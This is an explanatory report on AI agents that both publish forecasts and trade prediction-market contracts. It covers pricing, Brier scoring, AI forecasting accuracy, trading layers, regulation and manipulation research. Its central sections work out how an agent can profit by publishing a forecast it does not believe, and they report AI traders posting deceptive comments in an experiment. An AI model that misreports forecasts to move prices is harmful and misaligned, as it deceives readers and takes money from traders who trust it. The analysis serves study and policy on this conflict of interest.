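# Rules for AI agents that both publish forecasts and trade on prediction markets

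## Prediction markets, AI forecasters and agents that do both

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on whether stated events will happen, such as a cut in interest rates or a change of party control in the Senate. Newspapers quote the prices as forecasts. Over the past few years, AI systems have become another source of public forecasts. They search the web, reason about a question and return a probability, often with a long explanation. Some of the companies and researchers who run these systems also trade on the markets. A "dual-role agent" is an AI system that publishes forecasts of events on which it or its operator also trades. The operator is the person or company that runs the agent and owns the account. Such an agent can make money by being right before other traders are. It can also make money when its published forecast moves the price of a contract it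 already holds, whether or not the forecast is honest.

### Contracts, prices and resolution

An event contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a YES contract on a March rate cut trades at 60 cents. A buyer who holds it until it settles gains 40 cents if the cut happens and loses 60 cents if it doesn't. Someone who expects no cut can buy the opposite contract, NO, for about 40 cents. One YES and one NO together always pay $1, so the exchange can create a new pair whenever one person will pay 60 cents for YES and another will pay 40 cents for NO.

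Prices on a prediction market come from an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. One trader might offer to buy a contract at 59 cents while another offers to sell at 61. A trader who wants to trade immediately takes the best offer on the other side. If only 200 contracts are for sale at 61 cents and the next batch costs 64, a single order for 500 moves the price to 64. A "thin" book, one with few standing offers, is therefore easier to manipulate. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) is a test bed that replays recorded order books from Kalshi, the largest US prediction exchange, to trading programs. In its fee schedule, a trader who takes a standing offer pays 7% × price × (1 − price), or about 1.7 cents on a 60-cent contract. A trader who posts an offer and waits pays a quarter of that.

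Resolution is the decision, based on a source named in the contract, about whether the event happened and who gets paid. This is easy for a rate cut, which the Federal Reserve announces, but harder for some other contracts. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI model resolve by the rankings of Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, so traders have to forecast those rankings even if they think a different model is best. An essay in Asterisk (2026) by the head of the forecasting company FutureSearch objects that AI experts don't regard the votes as a credible measure.

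People read the 60-cent price as a 60% probability because informed traders can expect to profit when the price is far from what they believe. A trader's expected profit on each YES contract, before fees, is the probability they believe minus the price. Someone who believes 70% expects to make 10 cents, so they buy and push the price up, while someone who believes 50% sells and pushes it down. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), a test of AI estimates of economic statistics, therefore treats such prices as near-unbiased forecasts, following earlier work by the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz.

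Traders disagree, however, and the price is not simply their average view, a point that *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) takes from the economist Charles Manski. Suppose everyone stakes the same sum on whichever side they think is underpriced. At 60 cents, the two sides balance only if 60% of the money is on YES, because a dollar buys fewer YES contracts than NO contracts. The price therefore shows little more than that 60% of the money comes from traders who put the probability above 60%. The average belief across all traders could be as low as 36%, if everyone on the NO side is certain, or as high as 84%, if everyone on the YES side is.

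In practice, the accuracy of prices depends on the market. The Asterisk essay examined 6,797 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that its author judged potentially useful to the public. Heavier trading was associated with better accuracy in markets lasting 90 days or more, but the essay found no statistically significant relationship in shorter ones. Prices in thinly traded markets can be badly wrong. For example, a 2021 Kalshi contract on German COVID cases traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and resolved YES.

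### Grading a forecast

A forecaster who doesn't trade has no profit or loss, so tournaments grade each forecast against the outcome with a formula called a scoring rule. The most common is the Brier score. If the forecaster reports a probability *r*, the score is (1 − *r*)² when the event happens and *r*² when it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25.

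The Brier score has a useful property. A forecaster who believes *q* and reports *r* expects a score of

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

The first term on the right depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *r* = *q*. A rule that rewards honesty in this way is called "proper".

The penalty for a small lie is small, though. Reporting 75% when you believe 70% adds 0.0025 to the expected penalty, a hundredth of what a forecaster who knows nothing would get for saying 50%. Reporting 90% adds 0.04. The argument also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score, which stops being true once the forecaster has a position in the market.

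### Where the trading happens, and how much there is

Kalshi is a designated contract market, an exchange that is registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, and must police trading on its platform. Polymarket has two venues. Polymarket US is also a registered exchange, which the company built on a small licensed exchange it bought in 2025. The older venue runs on a blockchain and is not registered in the US, and traders there have historically needed little more than a crypto wallet. An agent can therefore face quite different rules depending on which Polymarket venue it uses.

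Trading has grown so fast that any figure is out of date within weeks. The most careful count, the Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026), found that sports drove most of the summer's growth on Kalshi and Polymarket. Pew's totals were $26 billion in May and $53 billion in July, according to a summary by the radio station KTRH, *Boosted by Sports, Online Prediction Markets Rake In Over $50 Billion* (2026). DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume Nears $20B as Polymarket US Takes Bigger Share* (2026) counted $19.46 billion in a single week in late September, and ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) put Kalshi's share at 80.5%.

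Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) reports October's total as $123.6 billion, citing a count by the crypto arm of the venture firm a16z. This second-hand figure is broadly consistent with the September week's trading, which scales up to roughly $83 billion a month, since the report's 58% monthly growth implies about $78 billion for September. Polymarket US accounted for about $14.8 billion of October's trading, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026). These are notional volumes, which normally count each contract at its $1 payout, so a long shot bought for five cents adds a full dollar to the total.

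Most of this money is on sports, which make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume by the Asterisk essay's estimate. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that trading on the 2026 midterm elections came to $2.7 billion, against $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections. The median market on risks such as wars, epidemics or bank failures drew $82,000 in the Asterisk sample. Polymarket's market on January 2026 inflation drew $69,472 in total, according to *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* People consult published forecasts on questions like these, and the sums are small enough that one well-funded account could move the price.

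### How good the AI forecasters are

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as expert humans. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a regular contest between AI bots and professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and ten professionals answered 99 of them (*FutureEval Spring Results*, 2026). In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1, Wilson (2026) reports that the ten professionals beat a team of the top ten bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the professionals and the top bots had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot in the summer round.

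A second comparison uses superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, led by one from the company Cassi AI. Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that the humans had made their forecasts once, in July 2024, working largely alone, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is fair, and the institute had itself listed the age of the human data as a caveat. The Metaculus result is better evidence because it doesn't have this weakness.

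Market prices are harder to beat. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, so an entrant could copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market. None scored demonstrably better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the market on an uncorrected test. The analysis also found that ordinary models rely heavily on the price. The benchmark's own baseline runs scored 68.1 on its index with the price in the prompt and 51.5 without it; always answering 50% would score 50.

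In two tests, AI models that could not see the market price forecast less accurately than the market. Lightning Rod Labs, a company that trains forecasting models, tested several on 251 live Polymarket questions in summer 2025. The market's Brier score was 0.170 (lower is better), and the best model, the company's own, scored 0.199. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four search services returned for 150 questions that opened in September 2026, then had language models forecast from those saved results. All of the models trailed the market. Where the gap was large, missing public information explained nearly three times as much of it as misreading the information found, and changing the search service affected scores more than changing the model did. Part of the gap may therefore come from poor search results, which a company with better data feeds could fix.

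None of this rules out trading profits, because a benchmark averages over every question, while a trader can skip the ones where the price looks right. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports meeting a founder of Preseen who described turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes the story. FutureSearch told him that it was beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. These are the companies' own accounts, and founders whose systems lose money have less reason to talk about them at conferences.

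### From a forecast to an order

A good probability is not yet a trade. Something has to choose which contracts to buy, how many, and when to stop. Raven-Agent, an open-source system that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, built and ran on Polymarket, puts those choices in a separate trading layer of fixed code. One module gathers prices, fees and news. A language model then gives a probability, with a confidence level and a short rationale that the system keeps for later audit. The trading layer takes over from there and ranks candidates by expected monthly return,

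(*q*/*p* − 1) × 30/*T*,

where *T* is the number of days to resolution. It keeps the top four and stakes on each a quarter of what the Kelly criterion, a formula for maximising long-run growth, would recommend:

¼ × (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) × bankroll.

For the same 60-cent contract, with *q* at 70%, 15 days to go and $1,000 in the account, the expected return is 16.7%, or 33% a month. The stake is $62.50, which buys 104 contracts. Before the order goes out, final checks can block it if the account already has too much at risk, on that event or overall.

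In a replay of the agent's archived decisions, betting $10 on every contract that looked underpriced lost 10.7%. Staking in proportion to the apparent advantage lost 55.5%, because the agent was often most wrong where it disagreed most with the market. The full trading layer made 15.9% ($131 on $820) over 42 trades. The same trades at a flat $10 each lost 4.7%, so a few large winning bets may account for the profit. The forecasts scored 0.329, worse than answering 50% every time, though the sample was hard because the archive holds only contracts where the agent disagreed with the price.

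Agents without such a layer have done badly. In Prediction Arena, an experiment described by Wang and colleagues, six leading language models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days with full control of their orders. All six lost money, between 16% and 31%, and they frequently ignored the advice on risk in their prompts. A small model in Arora and Malpani's test bed lost 2.8% across four replayed events, while a simple rule that buys after price dips and sells after rises made 1.7%. Newer models may well trade better. But a separate trading layer also means that a dual-role agent could trade on a different probability from the one its operator publishes, and only a record of both would show whether they match.

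### Who runs agents that do both

Forecasting companies come closest to the definition. Preseen says it has profited on Kalshi, and it publishes forecasts on its own site. When Alexander asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040, Preseen's public page gave 8.8% and FutureSearch's system gave 7%. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the company took third place in Metaculus's spring 2026 cup. Preseen, FutureSearch and a third company, Mantic, supplied probabilities and written reasoning for Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a public collection that sets AI forecasts beside those of human experts.

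Some researchers also run agents that both forecast and trade. Raven-Agent trades real money from a public Polymarket profile, and Wang and colleagues listed its open positions in their paper. These were seven bets, totalling $251, that events in politics, sport, commodities and other fields would not happen. Listing them amounts to publishing a view while openly holding the contracts. Many other research systems forecast but don't trade. xAI and Google DeepMind, for instance, have entered ForecastBench, a benchmark that involves no trading.

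In September 2026 the brokerage app Public began letting ordinary investors run AI agents on Kalshi's contracts. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how a customer states a strategy in plain words and the AI turns it into fixed rules. These might send an alert when the odds on a Federal Reserve decision change, or buy or sell automatically. The customer must approve the rules, and the agent cannot trade outside them. The customer therefore still decides the strategy, while the agent monitors the market and acts quickly. A customer would be operating a dual-role agent only if they also published an AI's forecasts on the same events, for example in a newsletter.

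Companies that both publish forecasts and trade are well documented, but there is little evidence of how often they do both on the same contract at the same time. Preseen does both, but its trading record and forecast pages don't show which positions it held on the day it published a forecast. A forecast about colds in 2040 also gives little to trade on. The clearest case is the small Raven-Agent account, which disclosed everything. The scarcity of documented cases doesn't show that the conflict is rare, because an operator who exploited it would have good reason to hide the position.

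On registered US exchanges, the Commodity Exchange Act applies whether a person or a program places the order. The Act and the CFTC's Rule 180.1 forbid fraud and deceptive manipulation, including false statements intended to move a price and some trading on confidential information. A separate provision forbids manipulating a price even without deceit. The Act also bans wash trades and spoofing. In a wash trade, the same owner is on both sides in order to record volume or a price without any change in risk. Spoofing is posting bids or offers while intending to cancel them before anyone trades against them. Exchanges must watch for all of these practices, helped by CFTC reporting rules that govern what the exchanges and the CFTC learn about each account.

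## How a published forecast becomes trading profit

Suppose an agent holds YES contracts on a rate cut and is about to publish its forecast. If readers trust the forecast, some of them will trade on it and move the price towards it. A very simple model is enough to calculate how far an agent that cares only about money should exaggerate, and how much it would earn by doing so.

### Buying, publishing, then selling

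Call the market price before publication *p*, the probability the agent actually believes *q*, and the probability it publishes *r*. After publication the price moves part of the way towards the forecast, to

*p* + λ(*r* − *p*),

where λ is the share of the gap that the market closes. If λ is 0, nobody pays attention. If λ is 1, the price jumps all the way to the forecast. An agent with *x* contracts gains *x*λ(*r* − *p*) from the move, provided it then sells.

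Publishing a number it doesn't believe also costs the agent something, and the model sets that cost at *k*(*r* − *q*)². The squared term is the expected Brier penalty for misreporting, and *k* converts it into dollars. Those dollars might be prize money lost in a forecasting tournament, or fees from subscribers who leave. The agent therefore picks *r* to maximise

*x*λ(*r* − *p*) − *k*(*r* − *q*)².

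Each small increase in *r* adds trading profit at the constant rate *x*λ and adds cost at the rate 2*k*(*r* − *q*), which starts at zero and climbs. The agent stops where the two rates are equal:

*r* = *q* + *x*λ/(2*k*).

The agent therefore publishes its true belief plus a markup. The markup is larger when the position is larger or the audience is more responsive, and smaller when the penalty for misreporting is higher. Neither *p* nor *q* appears in the markup, so two agents with the same position exaggerate by the same amount, even if one has excellent information and the other has none. Any position produces some exaggeration, because the penalty for a very small misreport is almost zero.

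Suppose the price is 40 cents, the agent's true belief is 50%, and it trades 10,000 contracts, with λ = 0.5 and *k* = $20,000. At that *k*, a misreport of ten percentage points costs $200. An honest forecast of 50% moves the price to 45 cents and earns the agent $500. The most profitable misreport, 62.5%, moves the price to 51.25 cents and earns $1,125. Subtracting an expected scoring cost of $312.50 leaves $812.50, which is $312.50 more than the honest forecast earns.

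In general, the gain from lying is (*x*λ)²/(4*k*), so doubling the position doubles the markup and quadruples the gain, to $1,250. Limiting the markup on the original 10,000 contracts to one percentage point would require a *k* of $250,000. Securities lawyers call this sequence scalping when the publisher conceals the position.

### What the model leaves out

Fees barely change the advantage of lying. At Kalshi's rate for taking standing offers, the fee for selling the 10,000 contracts is about $173 at 45 cents and $175 at 51.25 cents, so it reduces the profit by nearly the same amount in both cases.

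The agent's own effect on the price matters more. In the model, the agent sells everything at 51.25 cents, but in a thin order book its selling would push the price down, and its earlier buying would have pushed the price up. These costs grow faster than the position does, so they limit *x*, which the formula alone doesn't.

Another omission is that the agent can hold its contracts until they settle instead of selling them. If it believes the probability is 50%, publishing that forecast and holding gives it an expected profit of $1,000, compared with $812.50 from lying and selling. With the other numbers unchanged, lying and selling is more profitable only above 16,000 contracts. But holding carries a 50% chance of losing $4,000 and ties up money that might be needed elsewhere, so a cautious or impatient operator might still prefer to sell. An agent that knows no more than the market, and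 so believes the probability is 40%, expects no profit from holding but still nets $312.50 by publishing a forecast of 52.5% and selling.

### Publishing first, then buying

An agent can also profit if it holds no contracts when it publishes. Suppose the market price is 50 cents and the agent also puts the probability at 50%. It publishes a forecast of 30%, and with λ = 0.5 the price falls to 40 cents. The agent buys 10,000 contracts at that price and holds them to resolution. Each contract costs 40 cents and is worth 50 cents on average, so the agent expects to make $1,000.

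With *k* at $20,000, a 20-point misreport costs $800, which is most of the trading profit. The agent would do better to publish 37.5%, which nets the same $312.50 as before. The 20-point misreport would be the best choice only if *k* were $12,500.

In this version, the price has to be wrong only while the agent is buying. The agent doesn't need to find someone to buy the contracts later at an inflated price, because the exchange pays out based on the event's outcome. If the agent disclosed its holdings when it published the forecast, it would truthfully report none. The losers are the people who sold at 40 cents, some of whom did so because they believed the forecast.

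In both sequences the agent makes its money on a trade that contradicts its forecast. It sells at 51 cents a contract it has just valued at 62.5 cents, or buys at 40 cents one it has just valued at 30. Checking for such trades is useful, although an honest agent that publishes 50% and sells early at 45 cents also trades against its forecast. Requiring trades to match forecasts would not guarantee honest forecasts either. *Gurus and beliefs manipulation* models investors who follow a favourite guru's recommendations and gurus who act on the beliefs they announce. The gurus still choose their announcements taking into account the effect on prices, and other investors end up with distorted beliefs.

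### Reputation as a limit

A forecaster who keeps doing this may lose its audience, a risk the formula includes in *k*. The size of that risk depends on how easily readers can tell a lie from an honest mistake. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992), the classic paper in this area, studies people with private information about an asset, such as company insiders and newsletter gurus, who can make misleading announcements and trade on the result. If private information were perfect, one false announcement would expose the liar, but it is noisy, so honest announcers are sometimes wrong too and the public can never be sure whether an announcer is honest. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Benabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on trading may be needed.

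The worked example illustrates how slowly readers learn. Suppose a reader thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or to add 12.5 points to its true estimate, and the agent publishes 62.5%. The event has a 62.5% chance of happening if the agent is honest and a 50% chance if it is exaggerating. If the event doesn't happen, the reader's trust in the agent's honesty falls from 50% to 43%. If it does, trust rises to 56%, so an exaggerating agent improves its reputation half the time.

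A reputation based on overall accuracy is a weak deterrent to misreporting. AI agents publish far more forecasts than a newsletter writer could, which should help readers judge them, but an agent has an incentive to misreport only on the contracts it trades. If it lies by 12.5 percentage points on one forecast in a hundred, its expected average Brier score worsens by about 0.00016, which nobody would notice on a leaderboard. A good reputation may even make the problem worse, since a trusted forecaster has a higher λ.

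### When readers know about the position

So far the readers have taken the forecast at face value. Suppose instead that they know *x*, λ and *k*. They can then calculate the markup, subtract 12.5 points from the published 62.5% and recover the agent's true belief. The price goes to 45 cents, as it would have with an honest forecast.

The agent keeps exaggerating because readers would subtract the markup even from an honest forecast. If it published its true belief of 50%, they would infer a belief of 37.5% and push the price down to 38.75 cents, which would cost it $125. So it publishes 62.5% and pays the $312.50 scoring cost, without earning more than the $500 it would have made if it had been honest and readers had believed it. An operator in this position would be better off if it could prove that its forecasts were honest, and might welcome a rule that let it do so.

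Chen, Gao and colleagues analyze this more carefully in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*. In their example, a vaccine maker trades in a market on the severity of the coming flu season, and a health agency will use the final price to decide how many doses to buy. The company can profit in the market by trading accurately, and outside it if a high final price leads the agency to buy more doses. In their model, two participants trade once each, and the one with the outside incentive goes first.

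When both traders know about the outside incentive, there are often equilibria in which all the information reaches the price. A company with evidence of a bad flu season pushes the price so far that a company with evidence of a mild one wouldn't find it profitable to do the same. It loses some money in the market, and that loss makes the signal believable. In other equilibria, the company trades the same way whatever it knows, so its information never reaches the price, though Chen and colleagues argue that the informative equilibria are more natural. If the second trader is unsure whether the outside incentive exists, and the incentive is large enough, the price can't reveal all the information.

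An undisclosed position in the market puts readers in that last situation. They might suspect a markup, but they don't know whether to subtract nothing or 12 points, and whatever they subtract will be unfair to honest forecasters. The theory supports disclosing positions, but it also gives reason not to expect too much from disclosure. Readers need to know how large the position is, not just that it exists, and uninformative equilibria exist even when everyone fully understands the incentive.

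Chen and colleagues also describe a model by Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami that resembles the publish-then-buy sequence. Alice trades in one market, Bob draws conclusions from her trade and acts on them in a second, related market, and Alice then profits by correcting the mistake she led Bob to make. Alice misleads Bob by trading, so she has to risk money. An agent that publishes a misleading forecast puts no money at risk by doing so and damages only its record.

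### AI traders with and without comments

AI agents who read a published forecast may be harder or easier to fool than people. In the nearest experiment, Galanis (2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*) put three AI traders into a small prediction market and gave each of them private clues. In the easiest version, each trader learned the answer to one yes/no question, such as whether sales in country A would exceed 1 million, and the contract paid out if at least two of the three answers were yes. In the hardest, each trader knew two of the three answers and had to infer what the others had seen from their trades. The combined clues always settled the question, so the price in a perfectly efficient market would have ended at $0 or $1.

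In January 2026, twelve teams built from eight models traded 1,772 markets. In half of the markets, traders could post public comments. In a separate split, traders in half of the markets were told to maximise profit over all their trades, considering how each trade would affect others' beliefs, and traders in the other half were told to think only about the current round.

Neither comments nor strategic instructions detectably changed the accuracy of the final price. The median market priced the winning side at 91 cents. The median was close to $1 in the two easier versions, 73 cents in the third and 50 cents in the hardest, where the price was uninformative. The result for comments is fairly solid, because Galanis calculates that the design would have detected an average effect of about 7% of a standard deviation. For strategic instructions, the design can rule out only large average effects.

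Many comments were still misleading. Traders wrote private notes averaging 84 words and public comments averaging 40. Another AI model rated whether each comment revealed the trader's clue, withheld it or stated the opposite. The strategic instruction did not change these ratings. But telling traders the results of the earlier markets, including the finding that comments don't affect accuracy, more than doubled the odds of a more deceptive rating. That comparison is weaker than the others because the traders who were told the results ran in a separate, later batch.

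The deception was also poorly timed. Traders became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible lengths of a market, even when their market had more rounds left. Traders going first or second showed little or no extra honesty at their own last trade, when deception could no longer earn them a later profit. Galanis takes this as evidence that the models were reacting to these familiar round numbers rather than planning ahead.

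The null result does not show that misleading forecasts are harmless. The experiment measured the accuracy of the final price, and a liar can profit without affecting that accuracy. Total winnings in this kind of market depend only on the starting price, the final price and the outcome, so a false comment could move money from one trader to another without changing the accuracy figure. The experiment also had no publisher. The three traders were equals who knew the others were trading, and none had a record of good forecasts or an audience outside the market.

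The January results are also a poor guide to whether a current agent could plan a sequence as simple as publishing, waiting and selling, because the planning failures come from older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. In April 2026, Galanis reran the markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of markets ending close to the truth rose from 69% to 100% in the second-easiest version but stayed at about 17% in the hardest. Newer models have since overtaken those three as well.

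### How far readers move

Everything in the model depends on λ, and nobody seems to have measured it directly by recording what happens to a market price when a well-known AI system publishes a forecast. The evidence on individual people is better. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 69 participants made forecasts about city management, saw a piece of numerical advice and then revised their answers. When they saw recommendations from two AI sources, they put weight on both and kept only about a third on their own first judgment. The exact value of λ matters to a publisher because the reward for lying rises with the square of λ. If λ were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the markup in the first example would be ten points and the reward would be $200 instead of $312.50.

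The same experiment also tested deliberately distorted advice. In some rounds one of the two AI recommendations was wrong, and the researchers shifted the other in the opposite direction to cancel the error. People's final forecasts were more accurate on average than with unadjusted advice. The distortion was benign here, but a publisher with a trading position could use the same technique to shift people's beliefs in its favor.

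Liu and Sinchaisri's theory also suggests that competition between forecasters can make them exaggerate more. For example, if a reader starts at 40% and gives equal weight to that view and to each forecast, a publisher who wants to bring the reader to 50% needs to say 60%. If the reader also consults a rival forecaster who says 40%, the publisher needs to say 70%. The incentive to exaggerate eventually disappears when the reader trusts the rival so much that the publisher's forecast makes little difference. In their basic model exaggeration carries no penalty, whereas a high *k* would limit it.

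λ probably isn't a constant, either. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after qualitative advice from an opaque algorithm, suggests that they are slow to move, give weight to confidence, and respond differently depending on whether the advice confirms or contradicts what they already thought. A forecast that tells traders what they half believe may therefore move the price more than a surprising one does.

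There is little evidence on how strongly AI readers respond to a published forecast. Some forecasting systems read other forecasts by design. The prompt used in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) shows a model the probabilities and reasoning of two other forecasters and asks whether and how much it should update. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that adding the human crowd's forecast to the prompt produced no measurable gain in performance, but that result doesn't show how far the models moved. Dominus found that ordinary models rely heavily on a market price when they can see one, which suggests a fairly high λ, at least for numbers that a model has reason to trust. If many trading agents read the same published forecast, they could all move in the same direction.

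Readers who believe the forecast affect the price only if they trade. On a busy contract, traders who don't believe it will sell as the price rises, so λ could be close to zero even if most readers are persuaded. On a thinly traded contract, a single persuaded reader with a few thousand dollars might move the price most of the way to the forecast.

Public comments on Polymarket offer indirect evidence on this. *The Conversation Turns First* (Sultan, 2026) compared 63,720 comments with later trading in 79 non-political markets. Among comment periods in active markets, the amount of discussion predicted heavy trading over the next 18 hours almost as well as the trading history did. It was much less useful for predicting which side people would buy. Adding the volume, sentiment and stance of comments to a model based on past trades raised its score for predicting direction from 0.780 to 0.788,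 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. Comments tended to turn against the leading outcome before it lost the lead, in 23 of 27 markets, but this barely helped to forecast individual reversals. News could be driving both the comments and the trades, so these results don't isolate the effect of the comments. Most commenters also lack a track record that would give traders a reason to follow them.

An agent that plans to sell also needs the price to stay up long enough. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) uses transaction data from Polymarket's 2024 presidential market. After the June debate, the price of Donald Trump's contract jumped by 11.1 cents, but only 2 cents of the rise remained four hours later. On 10,000 contracts, the gain would have shrunk from $1,110 to $200. After the assassination attempt in July, a jump of 10.9 cents lasted the full four hours. Both jumps followed major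 news, and a rise caused by a forecast with no news behind it seems more likely to fade, as the debate jump did. But an agent can trade within seconds of publishing its forecast, so even a brief rise may be enough.

### The case for allowing it

A serious argument for letting forecasters trade on what they publish is that trading profit can pay for their research, and publication then brings the information to everyone else. Galanis cites one study in support of each half of this argument. Bossaerts and colleagues found that informed traders were a small minority in real prediction markets, that only they earned the profits expected from being informed, and that the markets containing them forecast better. Page and Siemroth found that prices in 664 experimental markets reflected nearly all public information but less than half of what traders knew privately. An agent that only traded might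 therefore leave much of its knowledge out of the price, and publishing would bring more of it in.

Publishing also lets the researcher profit sooner. The honest agent in the first example can take $500 now instead of waiting for an expected $1,000 at resolution. Earlier profits could make it worth studying questions that won't resolve for years.

In the model, lying can sometimes bring the price closer to the agent's true belief. If that belief is 50%, an honest forecast raises the price only to 45 cents, because readers move it only halfway from 40 cents to the forecast. The misreport raises it to 51.25 cents, which is much closer to 50. But this depends on the agent's information and its position both favoring a price move in the same direction. The table changes only the agent's belief, keeping the 10,000 contracts and the starting price of 40 cents.

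| True belief | Best misreport | Price after an honest forecast | Price after the misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 45 cents | 51.25 cents |
| 40% | 52.5% | 40 cents | 46.25 cents |
| 30% | 42.5% | 35 cents | 41.25 cents |

In the second row, the forecast makes a correct market price inaccurate. In the third, the agent has learned something that should lower the price, but it publishes a forecast that raises it. Anyone who relies on the forecast alone is misled by 12.5 points in every row.

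The argument about paying for research holds for honest forecasts, where better information means more profit, but not for the misreport. Lying adds the same $312.50 to the value of publishing and selling in all three rows, including the one where the agent knows nothing that the market doesn't. That gain comes from having an audience and a position, so an operator could collect it without doing any research.

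## Moving a market price by trading: experiments and past cases

An agent can also change what people believe by trading, without publishing a forecast. Newspapers and some AI systems treat a market price as a probability, so a large order changes the forecast they get. If a contract trades at 50 cents and someone buys everything on offer up to 60 cents, the event looks ten percentage points more likely because of the purchase alone.

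### Why other traders should push back

Suppose 50 cents was the right price. Anyone who still puts the probability at 50% can now buy NO for 40 cents and expect to get 50 cents back, and their buying pushes the YES price down again. Their profit comes from the manipulator, who bought contracts worth 50 cents at an average of about 55. Selling early doesn't help the manipulator, because those sales also push the price down. The manipulator makes money only if other people mistake the trade for information and buy too, or if the higher price is worth something outside the market. It might, for example, attract donations to a candidate who seems to be winning.

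Manipulators may make a market's price more accurate. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who wants the price near a target that the other traders don't know. In this model, the average target has no effect on the price. A less predictable target can raise accuracy, because badly priced orders increase the reward for being informed, which leads more traders to do research.

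All this requires traders who have their own view of the right price and enough money to act on it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, simulated a market with 11 equally wealthy traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. An outsider pushed the price from 50 to 55 cents. Once trading settled, the price had returned only about 40% of the way, because cautious traders with limited money won't take the whole other side of the outsider's bet for a small expected profit. Adding traders brought the price further back. When traders adopted the market price as their own belief, the price did not come back.

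### Manipulators in the laboratory

In a laboratory market, the experimenter knows the right answer, so any distortion is easy to measure. Hanson, Oprea and Porter ran an early test, published in 2006, with an asset that paid one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay and half knew the other, so together they could work out the payout. Some traders also earned a bonus that depended on the median price, so they had a reason to push it up. According to the literature review in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), the other traders knew the direction of the bias and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

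*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea and Porter, 2008) added observers who could watch the market but not trade. They had to predict whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Each trader had a clue that was right two-thirds of the time, and the manipulators earned a bonus for every observer they steered towards a target value unrelated to the truth. The manipulators tried to move the price, but there was no evidence that observers became less accurate.

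The manipulators in both experiments lost money on their bad trades, which discouraged them from pushing the price very hard. Deck and colleagues removed that restraint in 16 of their 20 rounds by including one manipulator who lost nothing on bad trades. This manipulator knew the asset's true value and earned money only when forecasters watching the market invested in the wrong outcome. The manipulators destroyed the market's ability to produce informative prices and misled the forecasters. Manipulation can therefore work, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would, because the experimenters deliberately favored the manipulators and ran only one session of each version. The distortion was mainly in completed trades, while the standing bids and offers remained informative, so a reader who checks the order book may be harder to fool than one who looks only at the last price.

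A failed manipulation can still do damage. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which decision-makers gave market prices too little weight when manipulators were present. Suspecting manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when there was none.

### Election markets that recovered

Prices in real election markets have mostly returned to their earlier levels after traders tried to move them, sometimes within minutes. The best evidence comes from Rhode and Strumpf's *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006), because they placed some of the trades themselves. During the 2000 US presidential campaign, one of them made 11 planned trades, totalling $3,116, on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university-run exchange where each participant could invest at most $500. A digit from the previous day's Dow Jones index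 decided which party to favor, so the trades carried no information. On average, the trades moved prices by about 4% in the intended direction within half an hour. Half of the effect disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve.

The Iowa Electronic Markets ran two linked markets on the election, one on which candidate would get the most votes and one on their vote shares. When the researcher traded in only one market, prices in the second barely moved, which suggests that other traders didn't think there had been any news. When the researcher traded in both at once, the effect took about a day to fade. The effect of trades late in the campaign also took about a day to fade, even though the market was larger by then. Rhode and Strumpf suggest that traders who joined late may have been less experienced and easier to fool.

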